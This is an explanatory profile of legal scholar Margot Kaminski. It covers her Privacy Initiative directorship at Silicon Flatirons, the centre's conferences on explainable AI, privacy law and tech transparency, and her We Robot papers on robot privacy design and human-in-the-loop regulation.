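# Margot Kaminski at Silicon Flatirons and in the AI law academic community

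## The Privacy Initiative and Kaminski's post at Silicon Flatirons

Margot Kaminski is a legal scholar who writes about privacy, freedom of expression and the law of artificial intelligence. She teaches at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder and directs the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons, the school's Center for Law, Technology, and Entrepreneurship. Since about 2018 she has mainly researched AI accountability, meaning the rules and practices that make those who build or use AI systems explain, justify and answer for what the systems do.

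Kaminski studied American history and literature at Harvard, worked for a literary agency in New York and graduated from Yale Law School in 2010. She clerked for a year for a federal appeals judge in Alaska, then was executive director of Yale's Information Society Project, a research centre for law and technology, from 2011 to 2014, and an assistant professor at Ohio State University until 2017. Colorado Law hired her that autumn, gave her tenure in 2020 and made her a full professor in 2023. In 2025 it named her Moses Lasky Professor, one of its highest faculty distinctions according to the school's *Professor Margot Kaminski Named Moses Lasky Professor of Law* (2025). Two Fulbright-Schuman grants paid for research in the Netherlands and Italy in 2018 and, in 2024, at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, where she was also a Fernand Braudel Senior Fellow. She has been a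 faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and she sat on state task forces on facial recognition and Colorado's AI Act.

The 2018 trip changed the subject of her research. She had gone to study how European privacy law deals with drones, while the European Union was overhauling its data protection rules, and she told Colorado Law that she came back with "a deep set of questions around regulating autonomous systems" and AI. She spent the next five or six years doing comparative work on those questions. Privacy law and AI regulation overlap because data protection law covers any AI system that runs on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, also has specific rules for decisions that software makes about people on its own.

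### AI accountability in plain words

In *Privacy in the Digital Age With Margot E. Kaminski*, a University of Colorado interview, Kaminski mentioned companies that scan job applicants' faces with software to detect emotions and extrapolate personality traits. If a company rejects an applicant because such a program gave her a low score, she will want to know why, and whether anyone at the company is prepared to defend the reason. If the recruiter can only tell her that the score was low, nobody has accounted for the decision, even if the program is good at picking staff.

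Explainability is the ability of an AI system, or of the people who use it, to give reasons for an output. Engineers and lawyers tend to want different reasons. When a program scores a job applicant's video, an engineer who suspects a fault wants to know which features of the video affected the score, and by how much. The applicant's lawyer wants to know whether the company relied on something the law forbids, such as a disability that affects her facial expression, and whether the score is relevant to the job. A complete and accurate printout of the program's internal weights might satisfy the engineer but give the lawyer no basis for an argument.

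Lawmakers often choose a simpler remedy and require a human in the loop, meaning a person with some part in a decision that an automated system makes or supports. Here that would be a recruiter who reviews the score before the rejection goes out. Kaminski said in the interview that people still handle odd cases and changes of context better than machines do, but that hybrids of people and machines have known weaknesses of their own, and that adding a person thoughtlessly creates new problems. A recruiter with a few seconds per file and no idea how the program works may approve whatever it recommends. Kaminski thinks lawmakers should require a person only if they know why they want one there and set that person up to succeed.

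She goes further about legal decisions. She does not think law, at least as an ideal, is suited to automation, because a legal decision also has to be legitimate and respect the dignity of the person it affects. More accuracy would not answer that objection. Her remark was about law, and it is harder to say whether the objection also applies to hiring by private employers.

Risk regulation tries to reduce harms before they happen, whereas an ordinary lawsuit compensates people afterwards. Kaminski compares it to environmental law. A common tool is the impact assessment, in which an organisation documents the harms a system may cause and how it will reduce them. Before using the face scanner, the company would have to check, for example, whether it misreads people with facial paralysis, and write down what it plans to do about it. This can catch a harm that is small for each applicant but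 affects thousands, none of whom could prove a case alone. It does little for an applicant who has already lost out on the job, and much depends on how honestly the company studies its own product. Kaminski told the University of Colorado that risk regulation brings "a particular set of policy baggage", and that most laws aimed at AI so far had taken this form.

### How the centre works

Phil Weiser, later Colorado's attorney general, founded Silicon Flatirons in 1999 as a conference series on telecommunications policy. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Our Story*, the law professor Tim Wu coined the term "network neutrality" at one of its conferences. The centre moved into entrepreneurship in 2006 and now covers most of technology law.

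Silicon Flatirons runs what it calls initiatives, each with a director, usually a professor, who plans events and publishes in one field. Its *Impact Report 2023–2024* lists seven. Kaminski led privacy, her colleague Harry Surden led artificial intelligence, Blake Reid led telecoms and platforms, and Brad Bernthal led entrepreneurship. Dale Hatfield and Keith Gremban shared radio spectrum. The intellectual property initiative was between directors, and broadband was a special programme for that year.

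The public conferences bring academics, officials, company lawyers and advocates to the law school, and the centre posts many of the recordings online. Roundtables are smaller and often private. One in June 2024 gathered 25 people from science, business, government and defence to discuss issues such as licensing and enforcement in space. Some of these meetings lead to published reports, which can reach regulators. In April 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, opened an inquiry into how well radio receivers cope with interference and cited several Silicon Flatirons reports in its notice, according to the centre's *Impact Report 2021–2022*. The credit for this belongs to Hatfield and JP de Vries of the spectrum initiative, not to the privacy side.

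Much of the centre's work involves students. In 2021–22 it placed twelve as research assistants, six in a summer programme in Washington and four in transactional law internships. It also sponsors the student-edited *Colorado Technology Law Journal*, which publishes papers from some of the conferences.

The two annual reports give these totals:

| | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and events | 19 | 19 |
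| Guest speakers | 91 | 157 |
| Attendees | more than 2,500 | more than 3,000 |
| Students engaged | 260 | 280 |
| Supporters (donors) | 61 | 40 |

The later column covers July 2023 to June 2024, so its figures are not current. The centre has stayed busy since then. Silicon Flatirons' *Archive* for 2026 includes a flagship conference in February, an AI conference in March and a student pitch night in August, with startup evenings in between. The table's figures are totals for the whole centre, and startup events account for a good share of the speakers. The totals show how large a platform Kaminski has access to, but they do not measure the Privacy Initiative itself.

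### The directorship

Kaminski has run the initiative for as long as she has been in Boulder. Her curriculum vitae, Colorado Law's *Margot E. Kaminski*, and the school's 2025 announcement both date her role as faculty director from 2017. The centre's directory page, Silicon Flatirons' *Margot Kaminski*, still listed her as Privacy Initiative Director in September 2026.

Silicon Flatirons' *Privacy Initiative* describes Kaminski's job briefly, committing the centre to hold regular events on information privacy and cybersecurity and to train students for careers in the field. Someone else handles fundraising and daily management. When Weiser left to become attorney general in 2019, the centre advertised for a successor to lead fundraising and external relations and oversee day-to-day work, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Executive Director Update*. Surden filled in for a while, followed by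 Amie Stepanovich and then Bernthal. Matt Schmit, a former Minnesota state senator, took over on 1 November 2025, according to Colorado Law's *Matt Schmit Joins Silicon Flatirons as New Executive Director* (2025). Kaminski has kept the privacy post throughout.

The initiative's activity varies from year to year. In 2021–22 only one event, a private roundtable, carried its name, although the centre also held public sessions on California privacy law, encryption and online anonymity. Two fellows worked with the initiative: Scott Skinner-Thompson, a colleague at the law school, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the main professional body in the field. For 2023–24 the centre grouped its events under technology policy, AI, entrepreneurship, students and community, with no heading for privacy, though the subject came up at the flagship conference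 and elsewhere. Kaminski's directorship is a standing role, so it does not establish that she organised any particular event on privacy. Her role in each of the conferences on explainable AI, privacy law and transparency has to be checked in that event's programme.

### Surden's Artificial Intelligence Initiative

Kaminski is a scholar of AI law, but much of the centre's AI programme falls outside her post. Surden directs the Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which holds the annual AI conference. He works on how computers can represent and apply law and on what language models mean for legal practice. Colorado Law (2025) credits him with the idea of "computable contracts", which are, in broad terms, contracts whose terms a computer can process. In her interview, Kaminski gave his fields as patent law and "a different area of AI". Roughly, Surden studies what AI can do for law and lawyers,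 while Kaminski's work is about what law should require of people who use AI on others. Their work overlaps, as both have written about autonomous systems and privacy.

In April 2024 the centre held a conference on AI and the Constitution, which covered how judges interpret legal texts as well as privacy and free speech, both subjects Kaminski works on. Surden organised it with the law school's Byron R. White Center, which works on constitutional law, and it served as that year's AI conference. Kaminski was at the EUI that spring, researching comparative AI law. The centre listed six events under AI that year, four of them in an ethics series it ran with the Daniels Fund Ethics Initiative. Kaminski is not among the 157 speakers listed for the whole year. She may still have helped behind the scenes, but the list gives no grounds for crediting her with any of the six AI events.

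The pattern was much the same two years later. Silicon Flatirons' *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Conference* on 6 March 2026 covered good uses of AI and the energy, water and land that data centres need. Surden gave the opening keynote and moderated a panel, and Kaminski was not on the programme. The division between the two is less sharp in teaching. When Kaminski gave her interview, the law school had no course on law and AI, which she regretted. Her later curriculum vitae lists The Law of AI among the courses she teaches, and she is writing a casebook on the subject with two co-authors.

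### Donors and advisers

Silicon Flatirons describes itself as "fully funded" by its donors in *Our Supporters*, and the University of Colorado Foundation manages the money. *SF Supporter Levels and Perks* (2023) lists annual levels from $500 to $100,000. Perks include the donor's logo on the website, free registrations, priority in the internship programme and, at many levels, invitations to roundtables closed to the public. The advertised perks do not include a say over topics or speakers.

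Many of the larger donors are companies with a direct stake in technology regulation. In 2023–24, Verizon and the cable operator Charter were in the top two tiers then in use, listed at $30,000 and $50,000. AT&T, Comcast, the industry laboratory CableLabs and the cable trade association NCTA were at the $20,000 level. Most of the other donors were law firms and private individuals. Google, Apple and Meta were on the 2021–22 list but not the 2023–24 one. The earlier list also included the Knight Foundation, a philanthropy, and Access Now, a digital-rights group, so the money has not come only from industry.

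The advisory board has a similar makeup. In 2023–24 it included policy staff or lawyers from AT&T, Google, Comcast, Charter, DISH and Lumen, along with law firm partners and the chief privacy officer of ADP, a payroll company. Several of these businesses handle vast amounts of personal data and are directly subject to privacy law.

Silicon Flatirons promises that its programming stays "staunchly unbiased and objective", and its *Mission, Vision, and Operational Principles* commits it to "intellectually honest" engagement. Neither statement includes rules about what donors may ask for, when speakers must disclose a sponsor's money, or who decides if a donor and an initiative director disagree. University policies on gifts and conflicts of interest may cover some of this, but neither statement mentions any.

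None of this shows that a donor has shaped an event. Companies with business before regulators have obvious reasons to take part in a well-attended policy conference, and a centre that wants real argument has reasons to invite them. Kaminski's own outside ties lean toward privacy advocacy. She has served on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which presses for stronger privacy protection. A charge of bias would need evidence more specific than a list of donors, such as a panel that left out a sponsor's critics or a report that softened its findings.

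## Conferences on explainable AI, privacy law and transparency

Kaminski had a visible role in three conferences at the law school between 2019 and 2022, but the first is the only one she is explicitly said to have organised.

### Explainable AI, May 2019

"Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Can We Hold Machines Accountable?" took place on 3 May 2019. Colorado Law's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Kaminski and Surden about the event, credits them with organising it. Kaminski said the idea came partly from the gap between what lawyers and computer scientists mean by an explanation.

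People who want explanations also disagree about what explanations are for. Some want them to find faults. If a program that advises judges on bail comes with an explanation of its recommendations, an auditor may notice that it relies on something it should ignore. On this view, an explanation is worth as much as the errors and biases it helps to catch, so a statistical test that catches more of them is the better tool. Others think the court owes the defendant reasons even when the program is accurate, because someone who cannot find out why a decision went against her cannot contest it. Kaminski called the first kind of value "instrumental" and tied the second to human dignity and autonomy.

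Her own answer was that "we probably need to do both". Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker had just proposed a federal bill that would make companies assess their algorithms for bias and reduce the risks they found. Kaminski thought this would be enough only for someone who cared only about fixing bias and trusted regulators to enforce the law strictly enough that companies would police themselves. She wanted system-wide rules like these, plus some way for individuals to see and contest decisions about themselves, and she has since argued for this at length in her scholarship.

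Surden was less sure that useful explanations were possible. He said that much of what engineers called an explanation in 2019 was a dry technical account of data and program structure, whereas most people who ask for an explanation want a justification. He did not know whether engineers could produce anything that would satisfy existing law. Even if they could, the lack of explanations might be minor compared with the larger social problems around AI.

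Surden's doubt weakens the individual half of Kaminski's proposal more than the system-wide half. A regulator can test a bail program for racial bias without knowing how it reached any particular score, but a defendant who wants to contest her own score needs to know something about how it was reached. She may not need to know much. If the court tells her that the score counted someone else's arrest, she can dispute it without knowing anything about the program's design. Contesting a score is harder when the facts are right but the program has learned a faulty pattern, and Surden's doubt still applies in those cases.

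The conference had four panels, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan moderated the first, on what problem explainability is supposed to solve. Three of the four speakers came from European universities: Mireille Hildebrandt from Brussels, and Max van Drunen and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius from the Netherlands. The fourth was Pauline Kim of Washington University in St. Louis. Surden then moderated a panel on explainability in computer science and in law. The panelists included Bradley Hayes, a computer scientist at Boulder, Joshua Kroll of Berkeley's School of Information, and legal scholars such as Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Pierre Schlag.

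Kaminski moderated the third panel, which compared legal approaches to explainability across countries. The speakers were Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown, Andrew Selbst of the research institute Data & Society, Gianclaudio Malgieri of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Michael Veale of University College London and Carlos Affonso Souza, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro. The comparison was of practical use because American law, unlike the EU's, did not regulate most automated decisions. Deven Desai of Georgia Tech moderated the last panel, on ways forward, whose speakers included Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford.

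The conference was mostly a meeting of scholars, although the organisers also hoped to advance knowledge for companies and governments. Of the nineteen panellists, only Michael Philips of Microsoft worked for a company, and none was a government official. Silicon Flatirons posted a recording but lists no report or joint statement. The clearest result was that Kaminski went on to write with some of the speakers, including Malgieri.

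### Privacy law, September 2019

Four months later, on 6 September, the centre held a conference called "The Near Future of U.S. Privacy Law". The United States still relied on a patchwork of state laws, industry-specific laws and general consumer protection law. The European Union's data protection regulation had taken effect the year before, California had passed its Consumer Privacy Act, and legislators elsewhere were proposing bills. The centre asked the speakers whether the country would recognise data privacy rights, as much of the world had done, and whether its choice would matter in practice, given how far EU and Californian law already reached.

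Amie Stepanovich, later the centre's executive director, moderated the panel on federal law. Its members included Ryan Calo of the University of Washington; Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group; and Reed Freeman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale. Skinner-Thompson moderated the second panel, on state and local law, including city bans on surveillance technology. That panel included Daniel Pietragallo, a lawyer in the Colorado attorney general's office; Ashkan Soltani, former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission; Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank; and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who had worked for the EU's data protection supervisor.

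Kaminski gave the welcome and introduction as director of the Privacy Initiative. Silicon Flatirons does not name an organiser, though an organiser would usually give the welcome, and the subject was in Kaminski's field. The only publication it lists from the day is a recording. Colorado started work on its own privacy law in 2019, but the law's sponsor, State Senator Robert Rodriguez, does not mention the conference in his long later account of the bill's origins.

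### Transparency, November 2022

The conference "Transparency and the Tech Sector" took place on 4 November 2022, a week after Elon Musk took over Twitter. Silicon Flatirons' *Transparency and the Tech Sector* describes it as a meeting of transparency's enthusiasts and sceptics, funded in part by the Knight Foundation. The centre later published a 128-page transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *Transparency and the Tech Sector Conference* (2023), so there is a record of what people argued at this event.

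Kaminski very probably organised the conference, perhaps with others. She opened the day, set out its questions, moderated the second panel and interviewed the closing speaker. One of her panellists, Amanda Shanor of the Wharton School, said "thank you for organizing" when answering her question. Jones, who moderated the last panel, mentioned that she and Kaminski had discussed its themes with a speaker beforehand. But nobody in the transcript calls Kaminski the organiser, and Blake Reid, to whose telecoms and platforms initiative the subject was also relevant, helped run the questions.

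Kaminski told three stories in her opening talk. Twitter had published transparency reports since 2012 without being legally required to, so a new owner could now stop. A 1973 US government report had proposed that there be no secret records about people. That idea now underlies privacy law around the world, but people constantly receive privacy notices and rarely have time to act on them. In Washington, DC, a program used 70 attributes to estimate whether defendants would reoffend or miss their trial. After testing, outside review and revisions, it was still about 7% more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Kaminski concluded that transparency is sometimes valuable, but that it can also be a "Band-Aid" or a first step towards regulation that never arrives.

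#### The case for compulsory disclosure

Julia Angwin, the journalist who founded The Markup, gave the best evidence that outsiders with data find things that companies and officials miss. At ProPublica, her team had collected some 18,000 risk scores for criminal defendants and checked whether the defendants went on to offend. The scores were right about 60% of the time. When they were wrong, they were twice as likely to label a Black defendant high risk as a white one. The team could get much of this material through public records laws because courts used the scoring program. Those laws didn't cover Facebook, so The Markup spent almost $1 million on a panel of users who let it inspect their news feeds. When asked what a freedom of information law for private companies should cover, Angwin named hiring algorithms first.

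She readily acknowledged that exposing a problem does not always lead to change. In 2016 she found that advertisers could hide housing ads from Black users on Facebook, which is illegal. She said the company removed the option only after four or five years and several lawsuits.

Christopher Morten of Columbia Law School made the strongest argument for a legal mandate, using an example from medicine. Drug companies resisted sharing clinical trial data for decades, and when sharing was voluntary they chose which results to release. Federal law now requires them to report results and methods. Morten put compliance at about 75%, which he called "pretty good" though not perfect, and he thought data sharing had improved greatly over 20 years. He also argued that more openness need not mean proportionately more harm. Researchers can sign agreements that limit what they do with patient records, and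 technical controls can stop them from downloading whole data sets.

Hannah Bloch-Wehba of Texas A&M made a related point about automated government decisions. A law could require disclosure only to a regulator, a court or the affected person, either before or after a decision. Publication deals with deliberate secrecy, she said, but does not help people understand a program too complex to follow.

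#### The case against

The speakers from companies worried about misuse and cost. Bri Riggio of the chat platform Discord pointed out that telling an adult why his account was removed may prompt him to destroy evidence if he is a child abuser. Andrea Maciejewski, a privacy lawyer and former student of Kaminski's, said that a company cannot answer a request for someone's data until it knows what it holds and where. She had never seen even a small company spend less than $50,000 finding this out, and the person asking might get 400 pages of unreadable metadata.

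Daphne Keller of Stanford, who had been at Google when it published its first transparency report, thought the burden of disclosure laws would fall hardest on smaller firms. Texas and Florida had passed laws that made platforms disclose how they decide which posts to remove or demote, and the industry was fighting both in court. YouTube was notifying nine million people about removed videos each quarter. Keller, citing the company's court filings, said the number would rise to a billion if the Texas law covered comments too. Google might cope with that, but a smaller platform would be tempted to replace subtle speech rules with crude ones that are cheaper to report on. Keller still wanted disclosure laws, provided courts made legislators tailor them to a purpose.

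Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University went further and objected on constitutional grounds to any law that forces publishers, which for him include social media platforms, to disclose their editorial rules, reasons or statistics. He argued that the government can't check whether such a disclosure is true without looking at the posts and second-guessing the publisher's decisions. An attorney general with a partisan motive can then punish a platform for moderation he dislikes by calling its disclosures false, and platforms will change what they publish to avoid this. Goldman thought independent audits would not solve the problem, because anyone who doubted the auditor would demand the same data again.

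This is a serious objection to disclosure about content moderation, and Keller gave the example of the Texas attorney general pursuing Twitter after it banned Donald Trump. The objection is much weaker against disclosure about hiring software or bail scores. Goldman himself told an audience member to distinguish a right to know what a company does with your data from a right to know what an editor was thinking. Companies may not respect that distinction. New York had just required audits of some automated hiring tools, and Bloch-Wehba expected employers or software makers to argue that this too was compelled speech.

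#### What Kaminski contributed

In her own panel, Kaminski suggested avoiding the problem of the 400-page reply by requiring a company to explain what its algorithm does, rather than hand over everything it holds. The 2019 conference had raised the same question, but this time a company lawyer, Maciejewski, was there to answer it. She said her clients would rather release all the data, because small legal teams struggle to work out what a more specific request covers. Shanor pointed out that American courts allow the government to make companies disclose facts more readily than opinions. She said companies would argue that an explanation is an opinion, though she did not think they should win.

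Kaminski also challenged Goldman from the audience. Silicon Flatirons labels the questioner "Student", but the moderator later called it "Margo's question". She observed that courts have long accepted his argument that forced disclosure chills speech when anonymous speakers make it, and that open records laws reflect it for officials deliberating over policy, but that it seems to lose its force when individuals make it for their own privacy. She then asked where he would draw the line between disclosure that threatens free speech and disclosure that serves it.

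Goldman compared platforms to newspapers and saw no difference that justified treating them differently. In the 1970s, he said, a local paper could ruin a politician, and nobody thought the government could make it explain why it endorsed his opponent. Bloch-Wehba replied that newspapers have also claimed editorial freedom as a defence against antitrust and labour law, and courts rejected that defence. Hers was the better answer to Kaminski's question, although she said she did not know where the limits would be.

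### Senator Rodriguez's keynote

Rodriguez, a prime sponsor of the Colorado Privacy Act, closed the conference by describing how he got it passed. He began in 2019 and modelled the bill on one that had failed in Washington State. Kaminski said that she teaches the Washington version as "the Microsoft bill", because Microsoft in effect helped to draft it, and Rodriguez agreed that he had probably worked most closely with Microsoft. He had wanted to make companies ask people's permission before using their data and to let people sue, but he gave up both provisions to win bipartisan votes.

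He refused to give up a single switch that lets people tell every website not to sell their data. After industry lobbyists spent half an hour telling him that the technology was unproven, he offered to go back to requiring permission and ended the call. He regretted accepting wording that exempted any entity covered by a federal financial privacy law. He learned from an article that he had "completely gutted" the bill's effect on the financial sector.

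Kaminski pressed Rodriguez on a limit to transparency in his own law. The law requires companies to assess the privacy risks of some of their data practices, but it exempts the assessments from open records requests, so the public cannot read them as regulators can. Rodriguez said the exemption protects companies with new products from competitors who could otherwise request the documents and copy them. He added that AI would need some sort of impact assessment too. He later said that companies need not face heavy regulation, but should have to "write down something of what you're doing and why".

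Rodriguez later sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so the 2024 text may not match what Colorado required by late 2026.

The keynote is weak evidence that the conference influenced that law, because Rodriguez had already named AI as a future subject in his prepared remarks, before Kaminski asked him anything, and the Wyden and Booker bill had included impact assessments for algorithms three years earlier. Her later seat on the state task force on the act is a firmer connection.

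### Smaller roles

Twelve days after the transparency conference, Kaminski gave a lunchtime lecture in an AI ethics series that the centre ran with the Daniels Fund Ethics Initiative. According to Silicon Flatirons, she spoke about regulating AI as a risk and about an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The lecture expanded on her 2019 interview, in which she had favoured both approaches.

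In April 2025 Kaminski was one of five panellists at "The Ethics of AI and Privacy", the last event of that year's ethics series. Melanie Kay, who directs the Daniels Fund programme at the law school, led the series, and Vivek Krishnamurthy, a colleague of Kaminski's, moderated. Silicon Flatirons lists among the topics the EU's approach to AI, how it differs from American state laws, and Colorado's efforts. The other speakers included Stevie DeGroff of the Colorado attorney general's office and Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

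She had a larger part in the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, an annual workshop for unfinished papers with no obligation to publish, which met in Boulder on 1 and 2 June 2023. *PLSC 2023*, the call for abstracts, names Kaminski and Skinner-Thompson as co-hosts, alongside the law school and Silicon Flatirons. A separate programme and planning committee invited the submissions, so hosting alone did not give her control over which papers got in.

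The workshop was much bigger than the centre's own conferences, with 78 papers in eight sessions and up to ten discussions running at once. Several papers dealt with AI accountability, including one on due process and arbitrary results in machine learning, and another on when secrecy about algorithms is unjustifiable. Kim, Brennan-Marquez, Jones, Calo, Bloch-Wehba and Morten, who had all spoken at the earlier events, presented or commented on papers. According to the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, Kaminski and Malgieri presented "The Stakes of Stakeholder Participation in Data Protection", with comments from Jim Graves of the Federal Communications Commission. Kaminski also commented on a paper by Nóra Ni Loideain about national security and EU data protection law.

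## Papers and commentary at the We Robot conference

We Robot is an annual conference on the law and policy of robots and AI. Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded it to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about the conflicts robots would cause, as the technology writer Wendy Grossman recounts in *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). It has met every year since 2012 except 2024, which the organisers skipped to move it from September back to April. Authors normally submit a full draft about a month ahead, and the conference posts it online. A discussant, rather than the author, leads the session on each paper by presenting its main themes and giving an opinion of them, according to We Robot's *Discussants and Moderators* (2016). The other participants then debate the paper, so the discussant has considerable influence over which parts get attention.

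### Kaminski's roles

Kaminski was part of this community by 2015. In an article on the law of automation published that year, Jones thanked Kaminski and four others from We Robot by name for their comments. "Humans in the Loop", which Kaminski co-wrote, later drew on the same article.

In 2016, while still at Ohio State, Kaminski was the discussant for "Siriously? Free Speech Rights for Artificial Intelligence", by Helen Norton of Colorado and Toni Massaro of Arizona. Norton and Massaro argued that American free speech law rests so heavily on listeners' interests and distrust of government that it offers few grounds for refusing to protect speech just because a machine produced it. Kaminski co-wrote a sequel with them, published in 2017.

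Kaminski had two papers on the programme in 2022. In 2023 she was the discussant for a double session on the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, according to Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023). Beatriz Botero Arcila's paper was about whether Europe's approach to AI liability would give redress to people whose fundamental rights an AI system had violated. Claire Boine and David Rolnick compared fitting general-purpose AI into the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The liability question was close to Kaminski's own work, since she had criticised the draft Act in one of her 2022 papers for giving affected individuals no rights. The question remains open because the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

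Kaminski may have had roles in other years too, but there is no good basis for calling her an organiser. She was not on the 2026 programme committee or the twelve-member 2023 committee, which included Jones, Calo and Froomkin. She also had no paper in the preliminary programme for the 2026 Berlin meeting (We Robot, 2026). That programme does not name the discussants.

### "Averting Robot Eyes"

Two roboticists from Oregon State University, Matthew Rueben and William Smart, presented a survey of privacy in human-robot interaction at the 2016 conference, according to Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016). A year later, Rueben, Smart, Kaminski, and the roboticist Cindy Grimm published "Averting Robot Eyes" in the *Maryland Law Review*. It is unclear whether they presented it at We Robot, though Smart and Grimm regularly took part in the conference's workshops.

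The essay is about home robots, which collect data as phones do but also move about, so they can enter a bedroom or come back at a bad moment. People may also treat a robot with a face as company and tell it things they would not type into a form. The authors proposed five design principles. Three come from data protection law: collect little data, say what it is for, and use it only for that. Another is that the robot should give people feedback and let them adjust what it does.

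The fifth and most original is "honest anthropomorphism", the idea that a robot's humanlike features should not mislead people about what it can do. A robot that turns its head away while someone undresses, but keeps filming through a camera in its chest, gives a false signal that a person would naturally trust. A privacy notice would do little about this, but an engineer could fix it by making the camera follow the head.

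### "Humans in the Loop"

The 2022 conference, at the University of Washington, opened with a paper by Kaminski, Rebecca Crootof of the University of Richmond and Nicholson Price. The *Vanderbilt Law Review* published the paper in March 2023. Price had earlier moderated a panel at the 2019 Boulder conference on explainable AI.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers' common habit of requiring a person to take part in a decision because an algorithm might get it wrong. Lawmakers assume that this will combine the machine's strength at repetitive work with the person's better judgement of odd situations. The authors call this the MABA-MABA trap, after "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". In practice, the person may lack training, the screen may leave out information she needs, or the machine may hand over to her too late.

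Their running example is the self-driving car. Software may follow the curves of a highway very well but be unable to handle debris in the road, so the obvious rule is to give the driver control when debris appears. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot shut itself off less than one second before impact. No driver can do much in that time, but legally the driver may now be in charge. Madeleine Elish had described this problem at We Robot in 2016, with Crootof as her discussant. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who is blamed for a failure they could not prevent.

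The authors define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, even if that person has no real effect on it. They chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, but they say it is misleading because people also design the system, choose its data and decide when to use it.

#### How law already puts people in, or keeps them out

Much of the article surveys existing law. Ben Green counted more than forty government policies that require some human oversight of algorithms. Law also affects human involvement in less obvious ways, often by accident.

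Medical software can avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration if it only advises a health professional who can check the basis of its advice. A team at Duke University worked with regulators to make sure its sepsis alert qualified for this exemption. Liability can also encourage developers to leave the final diagnosis to a doctor, who then takes the blame for mistakes. In other fields, the law doesn't address human involvement, and automation replaces people because it is faster and cheaper. Automated systems flagged 5.7 million of the about 6.1 million videos that YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020.

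American governments have another reason to add a person to automated decisions. Teachers in Houston challenged an algorithm that rated their work, because they could not find out how it produced the ratings. In 2017 a federal court refused to dismiss their due process claim before trial, and the case then settled. Such a claim is harder to win if an official made the final decision, so an agency can protect itself by adding an official, whether or not that improves the decisions.

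#### A benefits decision

Crootof and her co-authors list nine roles that a human in the loop might have. Suppose a state agency uses a program to score claims for disability benefits and a caseworker signs each decision. The last column applies the nine roles to the caseworker.

| Role | Purpose | What the caseworker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, unusual cases or bias | Notice that the program has counted an income twice |
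| Resilience | Cope when the system fails | Process urgent claims by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | Write down why the claim failed |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Hear her out before refusing |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Answer for the refusal on appeal |
| Stand-in | Represent human involvement and values | Sign, so that the agency can say a person took part |
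| Friction | Slow the process down | Wait a week before stopping payments |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | Stay employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Explain the form and the result |

These roles have different requirements, some of which conflict. A caseworker who is there to correct errors needs the claimant's file, enough time to read it and the authority to overrule the score, while one who is there only to bear responsibility needs none of these. If the legislature requires only that a human review each decision, the agency will be tempted to provide the cheapest kind of review, and a claimant whose income the program counted twice may be no better off.

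The authors want lawmakers to decide what purpose the person serves, take the setting into account, and then regulate the whole system of people and machines. They draw on railways, medical devices and nuclear power, where regulators have long paid attention to how people work with equipment. The US nuclear regulator has 563 pages of guidelines on things such as displays, alarms and workstations. For the benefits office, this approach could mean a screen that shows which facts lowered the score, a limit on caseload, and managers who do not penalise staff for disagreeing with the program. These measures would cost more than requiring a signature. The authors also admit that their advice is "inherently messy".

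They use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. It required developers to keep overseers aware of the tendency to defer to machines, without specifying how. Its preamble called for overseers to have competence, training and authority, but the binding text did not require this. A 2022 Colorado law on facial recognition did better on that point by requiring trained reviewers with power to change the decision. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with competence, training and authority.

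#### The discussion in Seattle

Grossman (2022) reported on the session in *Insert a human*. Andrew Selbst, who also spoke at the 2019 Boulder conference, said that the loop matters, not the human. Grossman also mentions people whose influence is easy to miss, such as a worker who adjusts the data she enters into a benefits system to help a particularly vulnerable child. In the example above, the clerk who types in the claim might affect the result more than the caseworker who signs it, and a law that regulates only the signature would not cover the clerk.

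The published article makes a similar point about European data protection law. That law's special rules on automated decisions apply only to "solely automated" ones, which in practice means decisions whose last step is automated. A program that filters cases earlier, before a person decides, may escape those rules. The authors thank both Selbst and We Robot but do not say what either changed. We Robot is one of eleven gatherings they thank, and they had been presenting the paper since a conference of American law schools in January 2020.

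#### Objections

The article takes no position on whether a person should be involved at all. The authors say this is partly because they generally can't agree with each other. Crootof calls Price's views on medical AI "Pollyannaish", and Price calls hers those of a "progress-hating monster".

Some critics think this leaves out the main question, which is whether to require a human at all. Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) contrasts the evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport with lawmakers' impulse to require a human anyway, and calls for law designed for humans *out* of the loop. Lobel may not have had this article in mind, but the challenge applies to it, because a legislature that follows its advice could spend a great deal on making human review work where the program would do better alone. The authors could answer that accuracy is only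 one of the nine purposes. If the caseworker is there to hear the claimant out, a more accurate program does not replace her. That answer is weaker for sepsis alerts, where patients mostly want the right diagnosis.

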